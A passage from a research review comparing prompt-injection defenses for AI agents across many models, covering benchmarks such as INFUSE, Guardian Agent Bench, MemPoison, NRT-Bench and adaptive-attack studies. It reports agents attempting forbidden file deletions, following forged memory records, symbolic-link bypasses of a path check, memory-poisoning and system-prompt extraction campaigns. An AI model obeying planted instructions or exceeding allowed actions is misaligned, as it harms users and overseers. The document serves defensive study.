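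Delimiters lowered the ASR on every model. Hardening lowered it most on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, by 68.6 points, and the lowest ASR with hardening was 1.4%, on Qwen3-4B. Rewriting lowered the mean ASR but raised the ASR by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. Delimiters therefore beat rewriting on those two models, as they did on average.

The increases may only reflect a difference in which tasks were tested. For these two models, the researchers tested rewriting on only seven of the ten tasks, while the undefended runs appear to cover all ten. Across the models in the full benchmark, the undefended ASR averaged about 43% on those seven tasks and 22% on the other three. Dropping the three would raise the average by about 6 points even if the agent behaved the same, which is more than either reported increase.

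The samples are also small, with twenty attacks on seven tasks giving 140 runs, so the increases amount to three or four runs on GPT-4o-mini and about seven on Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each attack succeeded, and in a check against judges from other companies, it was 2.4 points more lenient toward models of its own family. The mismatch in tasks affects all three prompt-level defenses on the same model in the same way, so it distorts comparisons between a defense and no defense more than comparisons among the three defenses.

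Rewriting might still depend on the model, because a model that fails to recognize a planted instruction may well copy it into the rewritten text. *INFUSE* used each agent's own model to do the rewriting. This avoided bringing a second model into the comparison, but it also meant that the defense changed from one agent to the next. With one fixed rewriter for all agents, a researcher could separate the quality of the rewriting from the agent's response to it.

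Utility varied more clearly across models. Hardening raised task completion under attack by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. Hardening had the lowest mean ASR, but a company using Gemma would have agents that completed fewer tasks, while one using Gemini would gain on both measures.

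### Safety instructions on strong and weak models

Instructions might help weak models most, because strong ones already do what the instructions ask. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guardian Agent Bench*, using six models and 580 scenarios in areas such as email, customer service and finance. In each scenario, the agent had to give a correct answer and make the right tool calls. About 31% contained a complication, such as missing data, an error message or a prompt injection.

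Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 0.4 points and Gemini-3-Pro 0.3, while GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. A 0.3-point change is about two of the 580 scenarios, and the model that graded the runs disagreed with human graders in 4 of 60 sampled cases, so the three strong models are best described as unaffected.

Naik and colleagues suggest that the instructions addressed DeepSeek's particular weakness, choosing the wrong tool. They also tested guardrails, in which a separate model checks each tool call before it runs. The guardrails helped all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and beat the instructions on every one. If the two defenses had been equally likely to win on each model, the chance of the guardrails winning all six comparisons would have been 1 in 64. Their lead over the instructions ranged from 2.2 points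 on DeepSeek to 5.3 on Opus 4.5.

*Guardian Agent Bench* and the study by Zhang and colleagues measured different things, so their results for strong models do not necessarily conflict. The prompts Zhang and colleagues tested had their largest relative effect on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest undefended ASR. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, most scenarios involve no attack, and an agent fails if it omits a necessary tool call. An instruction could therefore make a model more suspicious of planted text without much changing its score. Neither study supports a simple rule that prompts help weak models more.

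Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, compared four prompts on two models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 trials per combination of model and prompt. Each model recommended wireless earbuds from 40 Korean documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand. The attack backfired, as both models placed the brand in their top two in only 8% of trials with the injection, compared with 54% for Opus and 26% for Sonnet with clean documents. A successful defense would therefore bring the brand back to its original rate.

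| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 54% | 26% |
| Injection, no added prompt | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about prompt injection | 20% | 6% |
| Warning plus product criteria | 34% | 6% |
| Product criteria only | 36% | 22% |

The product criteria told the model to judge battery life, price and similar features. Paeng concludes that the effects of these prompts do not reproduce across models, and the results for the third prompt support this. The third prompt brought the brand back in 26% more of the trials on Opus, but on Sonnet it did so in one fewer trial than with no added prompt.

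The order of the four prompts is nevertheless almost the same on both models. Of the six pairs, five keep their order and one is tied on Sonnet, so tau is 0.83, or 0.91 with the correction for ties. Adding "no added prompt" as a fifth option lowers tau to 0.30, because that option ranks last on Opus and second on Sonnet. Results from either model would therefore support a similar choice among the four prompts, but they might lead to different decisions about whether to add the general or injection-specific warning at all.

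The reversals relative to no added prompt rest on very few trials. On Sonnet, the brand appeared in four trials without an added prompt, three with each injection warning and one with the general warning. The criteria-only prompt was the only one that stood out, with 11. The test also measured a different outcome from ASR and involved a single recommendation rather than an agent taking actions.

One version of the test shows the limits of asking a model to protect itself. The model had to state whether each document contained an injection before making its recommendation. Both models identified the injection in every trial and promised to treat the brand fairly in 96% of them. The brand still reached the top two in only 4% of trials on Opus and none on Sonnet.

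### A reported reversal that lost its support

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* makes the most direct claim that the ranking of prompt defenses reverses between models. Its agents could delete files, and attackers placed a forged record in the agent's memory, presented as having the authority to order a deletion. In earlier comparisons, a prompt designed for this type of attack eliminated GPT-4.1-mini's vulnerability but barely affected GPT-5.1, while a generic prompt did the opposite.

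The author no longer relies on the finding. According to an October 2026 revision, no log of the individual trials could be found, so nobody can check the counts or tell whether both models were tested under the same conditions. The reversal may have happened, but it can't count as evidence for now.

In the paper's later test, prompt defenses lowered the attack success rate to 0% or 1% on four models. That test can't show whether defense rankings stay stable across models, because rates that low leave almost no room for another defense to do better.

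Another experiment in the paper compared a system prompt that didn't prohibit deletion with one that gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. With a fixed attack and 200 trials per condition, the stricter prompt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on o4-mini from 96% to 40.5%. Three of the five models already had an ASR at or near zero, so the experiment couldn't show whether the stricter prompt would have helped them as much.

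The position of text in the conversation may also explain some interactions. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested the same attacks in two formats under the strict prompt, with 250 trials per model and format. The first format ended with a tool result and the second with a user message. The second format lowered the ASR on GPT-4.1-mini from 28.8% to 5.2%, but raised it on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 19.2% to 54.8%. The formats also differed in wording and number of turns, so the final message may not be the whole cause.

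This matters for defenses such as sandwiching, which change both the wording and the structure of the conversation. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which is trusted text, after the tool result. If models respond to that structure in opposite ways, the same defense could help one and harm another. But in the task-tampering results so far, sandwiching lowered the ASR on all five models. A fair comparison of prompts would still keep the text's position constant and change only the wording.

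Some of the zero ASRs in the format experiment are not evidence of resistance to attack, because the model also didn't perform the action when the user authorized it. In the first format, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview deleted no files when attacked, but it also carried out none of the 50 deletions that the user had properly authorized. In the second format, it carried out 26 authorized deletions.

### Carrying a trained defense to another model

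Unlike a prompt, a trained defense has to be rebuilt for each new model. To use SecAlign with another model, a developer has to get that model's weights, put the training examples in its conversation format, choose the training settings, train the model, and check that it can still do ordinary work. Companies that pay for access to a closed model usually can't do this themselves.

"The same defense" on two models therefore means the same recipe, and the result depends on how well each training run went. The earlier equation needs another term:

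log-odds of p(d, m) = M(m) + D(d) + I(d, m) + R(d, m).

Here d is the recipe, and R(d, m) is the effect of the particular training run, including its random starting point and any poorly chosen settings. With only one trained version of each model, I and R can't be told apart. A researcher would need to train several versions of each model to tell whether the recipe suits one model better or one run went well.

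*INFUSE* makes a small controlled comparison using two models that the developers of Meta-SecAlign had trained and released. It tests each trained model and the original it was trained from on the same 400 combinations of attack and task.

| Model | Original ASR | ASR after training | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% | −1.60 |

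Training helped both models by far more than chance would explain. The effect looks larger on the 70B model, but the evidence is only moderate. The two effects differ by 0.62 in log-odds, which is about two standard errors in a rough calculation that treats the four sets of runs as independent. Even if the difference is real, it could come from model size, the Llama version or the training run.

The comparison also can't rank training against prompts, because *INFUSE* tested hardening, delimiters and rewriting on five other models and a different selection of tasks. Hardening reduced ASR by a mean of 43.9 points, compared with 21.8 points for training on the 70B model, but hardening started from a much higher ASR. A useful test would run the original Llama models with the hardening prompt on the same 400 combinations. Combining the prompt with the trained model would then show whether the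 two defenses add to each other or overlap.

The resistance that providers train into commercial models complicates prompt comparisons in a similar way. Paeng found that models' responses to an injection can differ in direction as well as strength. The injection that lowered the brand's rate on Opus and Sonnet raised it on GPT-4o-mini from 17% to 40%. A prompt that made all three models ignore the injection would therefore raise the brand's rate on Opus and Sonnet and lower it on GPT-4o-mini.

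### Whether the safest models stay the safest

A company might also keep its defense fixed and compare models. In the task-tampering results, the models rank in the same order with no defense and with each of the four prompts. From lowest to highest ASR, they are Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Kendall's tau between any two of these five orders is 1. Some adjacent models have very similar ASRs, however; with sandwiching, for example, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4 all fall between 9.8% and 10.6%.

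In some cases, switching models would have reduced the risk from these attacks more than finding the best prompt. DeepSeek with its best prompt had an ASR of 16.6%, compared with 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5 without any defense.

A stable order of models doesn't imply a stable order of defenses, though. In the invented example, model Y has a lower ASR than model X in every condition, but the two defenses rank in opposite orders on the two models. This can happen when the gap between models is so large that an interaction reverses the defenses but not the models.

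Trained defenses may also change how models rank. Before SecAlign training, the larger Llama model had a higher ASR than the smaller one (29.6% against 25.8%), but after training its ASR was lower (7.8% against 11.5%). The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the change could be due to chance. Still, a company that chose the smaller model for its lower original ASR, planning to train it afterwards, could not have been sure of ending up with the safer agent.

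## Controlled comparisons of defenses that work outside the model

Filters, separate guard models and enforced rules don't need the agent's model to obey them, so their ranking should change less between models than a ranking of prompts. Some results suggest this. In the task-tampering comparison, the attack success rate was similar on every model with DRIFT's text removal but varied widely with the tailored prompt. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, guardrails beat safety instructions on all six models.

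These defenses are only partly independent of the agent's model, which still determines what actions the agent attempts, how it responds to text that gets past a filter, and how it finishes a task under the restrictions. Many guards are themselves language models.

### How an enforced rule blocks a tool call

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* also tests its file-deleting agents with a reference monitor, which is software that checks every sensitive action an agent requests and refuses any that its policy doesn't allow. The monitor works in five steps:

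1. Before calling the model, the software may issue a permit to delete files in one folder. The model never sees the permit.
2. When a memory record arrives, the software checks its signature (a code that only holders of a secret key can compute), its age, and whether it has appeared before. It discards any record that fails, so the model never reads it.
3. The model reads the accepted records and outputs a tool call that names a location to delete.
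4. The software looks for a permit, follows any symbolic links (files that merely point to another location), and tests whether the real location is inside the permitted folder.
5. If the location passes, the software deletes the files. Otherwise it refuses and tells the model, which may try again.

Planted text can change what the model requests in step 3, but it can't change the result of the test in step 4.

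### What zero executions measure

The paper reports 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the files compared before and after each trial. No trial removed a file outside the permitted folder. If this result is treated as an ordinary attack success rate, the true rate would be below about 0.2%, at 95% confidence.

That reading would be wrong, because 750 of the trials ended before the software called any model. Those trials used forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned records, which the software rejected in step 2, so the result would have been the same with any model. In the other 600 trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside a permitted folder and 127 attempts to delete without a permit.

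The check is deterministic, so even those attempts don't estimate a probability in the usual sense. A given location gets the same answer every time, and only a new kind of request can reveal a fault. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the model named a symbolic link that sat inside the permitted folder but pointed outside it. An earlier version of the check, which compared only the text of the path, would have allowed all 34 and caused deletions outside the folder in 28 of 36 trials. The models' outputs were the same for both versions, so the difference between 0 and 28 trials with such deletions comes entirely from the check's code.

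The zero also hides differences in how often models attempt a forbidden action. In an earlier test, GPT-4.1-mini attempted a forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in every trial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The software rejected every call, so all four models had an execution rate of zero. If the software had a bug, the risk would be much lower with Haiku than with the other three.

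### Attacks that the rule permits

An enforced rule stops only what its policy forbids. In 42 trials, the planted text came in a properly signed record and contained an instruction to delete something inside a folder for which the software had issued a permit. The agent carried out the deletion in 31 trials (74%, 95% interval 59% to 85%). The monitor worked as designed, but it could not distinguish a deletion the attacker wanted from one the user wanted.

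The model's behavior matters again for these permitted actions. In the paper, successful attacks rose from 31 to 36 when the limit on the length of each response was higher, and Claude accounted for the whole increase.

The same limit distorted the utility results. With a properly authorized deletion, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 48 of 50 trials and Gemini in 47. Claude succeeded in only 25 because the limit cut off its tool calls before they were complete. With a higher limit, Claude succeeded in 49 of 50, so the original gap came from the limit rather than from a strong interaction between defense and model.

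### Equal security, unequal utility

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their defense of the same name on more models. The defense checks incoming text with fixed rules, then with a language model, and blocks the text if either check labels it malicious. They kept the same coding agent and 240 attack cases, and changed the model. They measured utility as the share of cases that the agent completed safely.

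| Model | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.4% | 59.2% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.3% | 49.2% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.4% | 25.8% |

The highest ASR was eight successful attacks out of 240. Liang and colleagues conclude that the protection doesn't depend on the particular model. The low rates fit that conclusion, but the test didn't run each model without CAITLYN, so some of the nine may have resisted most of these attacks without it. In the paper's main test, the same agent had an ASR of 33.3% without a defense and 2.9% with CAITLYN.

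Utility varies much more than ASR across models, so a ranking that combines the two could change with the model. Suppose a rival defense lets through 5% of attacks and leaves the agent completing 50% of tasks on both models, and a company considers one successful attack as bad as two unfinished tasks. The rival scores 50 − 2 × 5 = 40. CAITLYN scores 59.2 − 2 × 1.7 = 55.8 on Kimi-K3 but 27.9 on MiniMax-M3, so it outranks the rival only on Kimi-K3.

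This reversal assumes that the rival's utility is the same on both models. If MiniMax-M3 is worse at the tasks, the rival's utility would fall too, and the ranking might hold. If CAITLYN blocks more legitimate text when MiniMax-M3 does the inspecting, only CAITLYN's utility would fall. Liang and colleagues favor the explanation that MiniMax-M3 is worse at the tasks. Undefended runs would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. A measure of false alarms would have helped too, but this set of attacks has no harmless cases on which to measure them.

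CaMeL ranked first on security on all five models in the task-tampering comparison, with the lowest ASR of nine defenses. The evidence doesn't show whether its utility also holds across models. Its utility under attack was far higher on AgentDojo with Gemini-2.5 Flash than on AgentDyn with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but that difference could come from the benchmark rather than the model, since a fixed plan may work poorly on AgentDyn's longer tasks.

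The choice of model could still affect CaMeL's results, because a language model writes the plan that the software then enforces. A model that plans poorly would fail more tasks without letting more attacks through. Researchers would need to run CaMeL and competing defenses on the same benchmark with several models to find out whether this changes CaMeL's place in a ranking that combines task completion and security.

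### The model inside the guard

In the CAITLYN test, the same model ran the agent and inspected the text, so each change of model also changed the defense. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two roles. The defense uses a language model to check whether a tool's output contains an injected instruction, then removes the text that the model identifies. Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and tried four models as the guard. They compared PromptArmor with six other defenses on AgentDojo, counting an attack as successful if any of its four versions worked.

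| Guard model | ASR | Rank by ASR | Utility under attack | Rank by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.84% | 3 | 51.35% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47% | 1 | 68.68% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00% | 1 | 72.02% | 2 |
| o4-mini | 0.08% | 1 | 76.35% | 2 |

PromptArmor ranks first with three of the four guard models, but with GPT-3.5 as the guard it ranks behind the tool filter (0.79%) and MELON (3.18%). The agent's model stayed the same, so the difference in rank is due entirely to the guard. The three stronger guards differ by less than half a percentage point in ASR, which suggests that the choice of guard model matters much less once the guard is capable enough.

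Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with open models from the Qwen3 family. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, made almost no errors, but the smallest, with 0.6 billion, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean tool outputs. When the smallest model reasoned before answering, it missed 75.71% of contaminated outputs instead.

PromptArmor's results depend on the guard's prompt as well as the guard model, so a published result applies to a particular combination of the two. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection", so Shi and colleagues added a definition to its prompt. This lowered the ASR from 34.50% to 6.84%, but it also lowered utility under attack from 70.07% to 51.35%, because the guard flagged far more clean text. The newer models performed equally well with different prompts.

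The equation for attack success needs the guard model, g, as well as the agent's model, m:

log-odds of p(d, g, m) = M(m) + D(d, g) + I(d, g, m).

A company that replaces the agent's model but keeps its guard changes only one component. If the same model serves as both agent and guard, replacing it changes both, and any difference in the results could come from either change. Testing three guards with three agent models, in all nine combinations, would separate the two effects.

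### A guardrail stack with opposite effects on two models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which a defense outside the model does not carry over from one model to another. Five agents run a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sends them messages, such as fake orders from a manager. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines without a language model as judge. The defense combines ten guardrails, including signature checks on incoming messages, two-person approval for major actions, and a requirement to cite a written procedure.

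The guardrails lowered average ASR across four settings by 6.9 percentage points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each setting, the plant either starts normally or develops a coolant leak, and the agents work either with or without a safety advisor agent that reviews the others' decisions. The table shows ASR without and with the guardrails.

| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
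|---|---|---|
| Normal start, advisor | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal start, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, advisor | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All four | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

In Lee and colleagues' own figures, the direction of the effect changes between settings on both models, although the researchers write that it depends on the model and not on the setting. The overall averages are also uncertain. With about 288 sessions per condition, the two models' effects differ by 9.0 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. This rough estimate treats sessions as independent, but many share an attack strategy, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

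Lee and colleagues note that the guardrails act only on structured output, such as a formal request for an action or a citation of a procedure, so they have less to act on if Claude writes more of its harmful responses as ordinary prose. They call this explanation plausible but didn't test it. They could have counted how often each model produced structured output in successful attacks, or required both models to use the same format. The explanation also doesn't account for the rise in ASR, because a guardrail that never acts should leave the ASR unchanged.

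The settings without an advisor also count against the explanation, because the guardrails' average effect there was less than one point on either model. With an advisor, the guardrails lowered ASR by 13.9 points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 4.9 points on Claude. The difference between models appears only when the guardrails are combined with the advisor, which runs on the same model as the other agents. Each change in the table has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so this pattern needs confirmation.

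Lee and colleagues found some support for it in the logs. The advisor running on Claude approved many requests based on false authority that the advisor running on GPT-5.4-mini rejected. Averaged over the four settings, though, adding the advisor lowered ASR by about 3 points on each model.

In these figures, guardrails without an advisor also had a lower mean ASR than an advisor without guardrails on GPT-5.4-mini (25.0% against 29.2%), but a higher one on Claude (38.9% against 33.3%). The ranking reverses, but neither gap is larger than its standard error. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so some of the difference may come from the attacks. *NRT-Bench* is good evidence that a guardrail stack needs testing on each model, but weak evidence about which defense ranks higher on which model.

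### Fixed filters on ten models

The remaining design keeps the guard fixed and changes only the agent's model. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and 1,227 attacks on agents' long-term memory. Some attacks store a single false record, such as a new address for a company's software. Others split the false information across several records that look harmless on their own, or store an instruction that takes effect only in a later situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

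Most of the defenses screen a record before the agent stores it, without involving the agent's model. One uses a language model, always Qwen3-8B, as a judge. The table shows the mean ASR (the paper's "behavioral corruption rate") over the ten models for some of the defenses.

| Defense | All attacks | Single record | Split | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
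| Lower weight for less trusted sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Check for conflicts with stored records | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combination of three defenses | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The undefended ASR was at least 54.7% on every model, so floor effects are not a problem. Gao and colleagues report that the broad pattern held across models. Defenses that screened records before storage lowered ASR substantially, and those that looked for statistically unusual text were less reliable. However, the relative strength of individual defenses varied by model family. Gao and colleagues show the results for each model only in a bar chart and do not say which defenses changed places or whether the differences exceed chance. The results therefore support a stable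 division into stronger and weaker groups more than a stable order within them.

A filter that makes the same decisions for every model can still change rank between models, because filters miss different attacks and models are vulnerable to different attacks. Suppose filter A misses 20 crude attacks and filter B misses 20 subtle ones. If 15 of the crude attacks and 5 of the subtle ones succeed against a model, that model is safer with B. The ranking reverses for a model with the opposite weaknesses.

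The conflict check works better than the language model judge against single false records, but the judge works better against delayed attacks. The judge leads overall partly because delayed attacks make up about half of the benchmark. The order could reverse on a model that resisted delayed attacks but was often misled by single false records. All ten models were more vulnerable to delayed attacks, so the judge should stay ahead on all of them if each defense stops the same share of each type of attack on every model.

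Individual attacks may vary more between models than these broad types do. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks on four models. Fifty succeeded against at least one model, and none against all four. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, about 55 attacks would have succeeded against at least one model, and almost certainly none against all four. The small overlap could therefore reflect different weaknesses or chance in a single run of each attack.

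A filter that missed nothing would remove this source of rank changes, but the results could still depend somewhat on the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* simulated such a filter on 37 models by replacing the planted text in scripted conversations with a notice that verification had failed. The mean ASR fell from 65.1% to 4.8% on OpenAI's models and from 43.7% to 0% on Google's. It was 0% on Anthropic's models with or without the filter.

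When the planted text had been in a single memory record or tool output, none of the 10,245 filtered responses included the forbidden action. The remaining failures came from two other scenarios, in which some OpenAI models took the action even though the attacker's text was gone. In one of these scenarios, the conversation still ended with a general request to proceed with scheduled maintenance.

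## Adaptive attacks and the order of defenses

Most of the comparisons so far used attack texts written before anyone chose the defenses. A real attacker who fails can change the text and try again, as an adaptive attack does. Defenses that rank high against a fixed list of attack texts can rank much lower against an adaptive attack.

### Why a fixed list can give the wrong order

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued against testing language model defenses on fixed attacks. Computer security has long assumed that attackers know how a defense works and have the resources to study it, but papers on prompt injection mostly reused attacks that others had published. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked each defense in a loop, proposing texts, scoring the responses and revising the most promising texts. They used trained attacker models, automated search and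 a contest with over 500 human participants. They broke all 12 defenses they tried, most of them in over 90% of cases, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Testing a defense on a fixed list measures how many known attacks it stops. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so how hard it is to find one matters more. Suppose filter A stops 99 of 100 listed attacks because it recognizes their usual wording, while filter B stops 80. If rewording easily defeats A but rarely defeats B, B ranks above A against an adaptive attacker.

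*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a change of this kind in web-browsing agents. The attack pages show an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button starts a malicious download or opens a page the attacker controls. Both types of agent tested use Qwen3-VL-8B, but one reads the page's code as well as a screenshot, while the other sees only the screenshot. The adaptive attacker had up to ten tries per page to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. The table gives the ASR on 180 pages per agent type, with three runs per page.

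| Defense | Code and screenshot, fixed | Adaptive | Screenshot only, fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (screenshot filter) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (examples in the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| All others | 87.0–93.7% | 92.0–97.4% | 91.5–98.7% | 95.9–99.3% |

SnapGuard ranks first by a wide margin on fixed pages, but adaptive attacks put DeAction ahead of it on one type of agent and ICD ahead of it on the other. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the attacker could influence. The new leads are only 6.5 and 8.5 points, so the evidence for SnapGuard's sharp decline is much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the agent that reads code.

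### One attacker, seven defenses, four models

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results aren't meant to compare defenses, since they tested different defenses on different benchmarks. But they ran the same automated search against seven of the defenses on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. For ProtectAI, they excluded a few attacker goals that the filter made impossible. They left out CaMeL and the tool filter, which set the agent's steps or tools in advance, because attacks on them would necessarily fail in most of these scenarios. Each cell gives the ASR with AgentDojo's fixed attack, then with the search.

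| Defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| ProtectAI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
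| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

The ranking of defenses under the fixed attack poorly predicts their ranking under the adaptive attack. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from these figures, is 0.57 on Gemini, 0.10 on Llama, and 0.19 on Meta-SecAlign. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeds, so it gives no ranking of the defenses.

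Adaptive attacks make the order of defenses more consistent across the three models other than GPT-5 Mini, raising the average tau between them from 0.41 to 0.75. The order on GPT-5 Mini is nearly uncorrelated with the others, with taus between −0.10 and 0.10. Spotlighting has the lowest ASR on GPT-5 Mini (47%), but its ASR is within a point of the highest on each of the other three models. MELON's ASR is 24 points higher than spotlighting's on GPT-5 Mini and 4 to 15 points lower on the other three.

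A gap of 24 points with 80 scenarios is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios. However, the search varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting's lead on that model may therefore mean only that it slows the attacker down.

Unlike the other defenses, PIGuard stays at or near the top of the ranking on every model. Under fixed attacks, it ranks first or ties for first on all of them. Under adaptive attacks, it ranks first on three models and second by two points on GPT-5 Mini. However, agents protected by PIGuard completed only 31% to 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% to 74% for undefended agents.

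### How long the attacker keeps trying

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied much longer attacks. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They made over 20,000 attempts to extract three secrets from a chat application's system prompt, testing eight defenses and a baseline with no defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran both the application and the attacker, which sent ten messages per round and revised them between rounds.

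All five defenses that used only instructions or input screening eventually leaked severely, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Input screening failed in round 39, security rules in the prompt in round 49, delimiters in round 84, priority levels for instructions in round 247, and a sandwich defense, which places security rules at both ends of the prompt, in round 277. In a 25-round test, the sandwich defense had leaked in only 0.4% of attempts and revealed only a fragment of text. Over 277 rounds, it leaked in 3.8% of attempts, and the worst leak scored 0.95.

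Output filtering is an enforced rule that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. The two configurations that included it leaked nothing in six further runs of 500 rounds, but the scoring also relied on text matching, so an encoded secret could have escaped both the filter and the count. Every defense that relied on the model leaked something. A combination of all the defenses except the filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but its worst score was 0.10 and a single secret scores 0.30, so it never revealed a secret.

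The order in which the defenses broke is weak evidence about their strength, because each faced only one long campaign. Rounds 277 and 39 differ by a factor of about seven. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same in every round, the breaking rounds of two equally strong defenses would differ by at least that factor about a quarter of the time.

The cross-model part of the study tested only undefended models, so it does not show that this order of defenses holds across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model served as its own attacker, so Claude may have leaked more slowly because it was better at resisting attacks or because it was worse at carrying them out.

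A simple calculation shows how the number of attempts affects a ranking. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose q is 0.5% with defense A and 2% with defense B. After 10 attempts, the attacker has beaten A in 5% of cases and B in 18%. After 100 attempts, the figures are 39% and 87%, and after 800 they are 98% and nearly 100%. A is better at every point, but the difference is easiest to detect with a medium number of attempts. Too few attempts produce a floor effect, and too many produce a ceiling effect, where every defense fails and the order among them is mostly noise.

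### Each pairing faces different attacks

A fixed list of attacks exposes every defense to the same texts on every model. An adaptive attacker searches for new attacks against each pairing of defense and model, so the result depends partly on how well the search went. With only one search per pairing, the luck of the search can't be separated from the defense-by-model interaction, and the same problem arises when a trained defense is trained only once. An apparent rank reversal could mean that the defense suits one model better, or that the attacker happened to find a good attack on the other.

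Human attackers make this problem worse. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the share was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that only removes suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent so much easier to attack. The difference more likely comes from who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted text that had worked.

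Later work has also varied the attacker's strength. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested seven target models on 100 scenarios, using teams of AI agents that share notes as they search for a working injection. They compared four attackers, each driven by a different Gemini model. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 79% of scenarios against the weakest attacker, but in only 31% against the strongest. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share fell only from 100% to 87%, so the gap between the two models grew from 21 to 56 percentage points.

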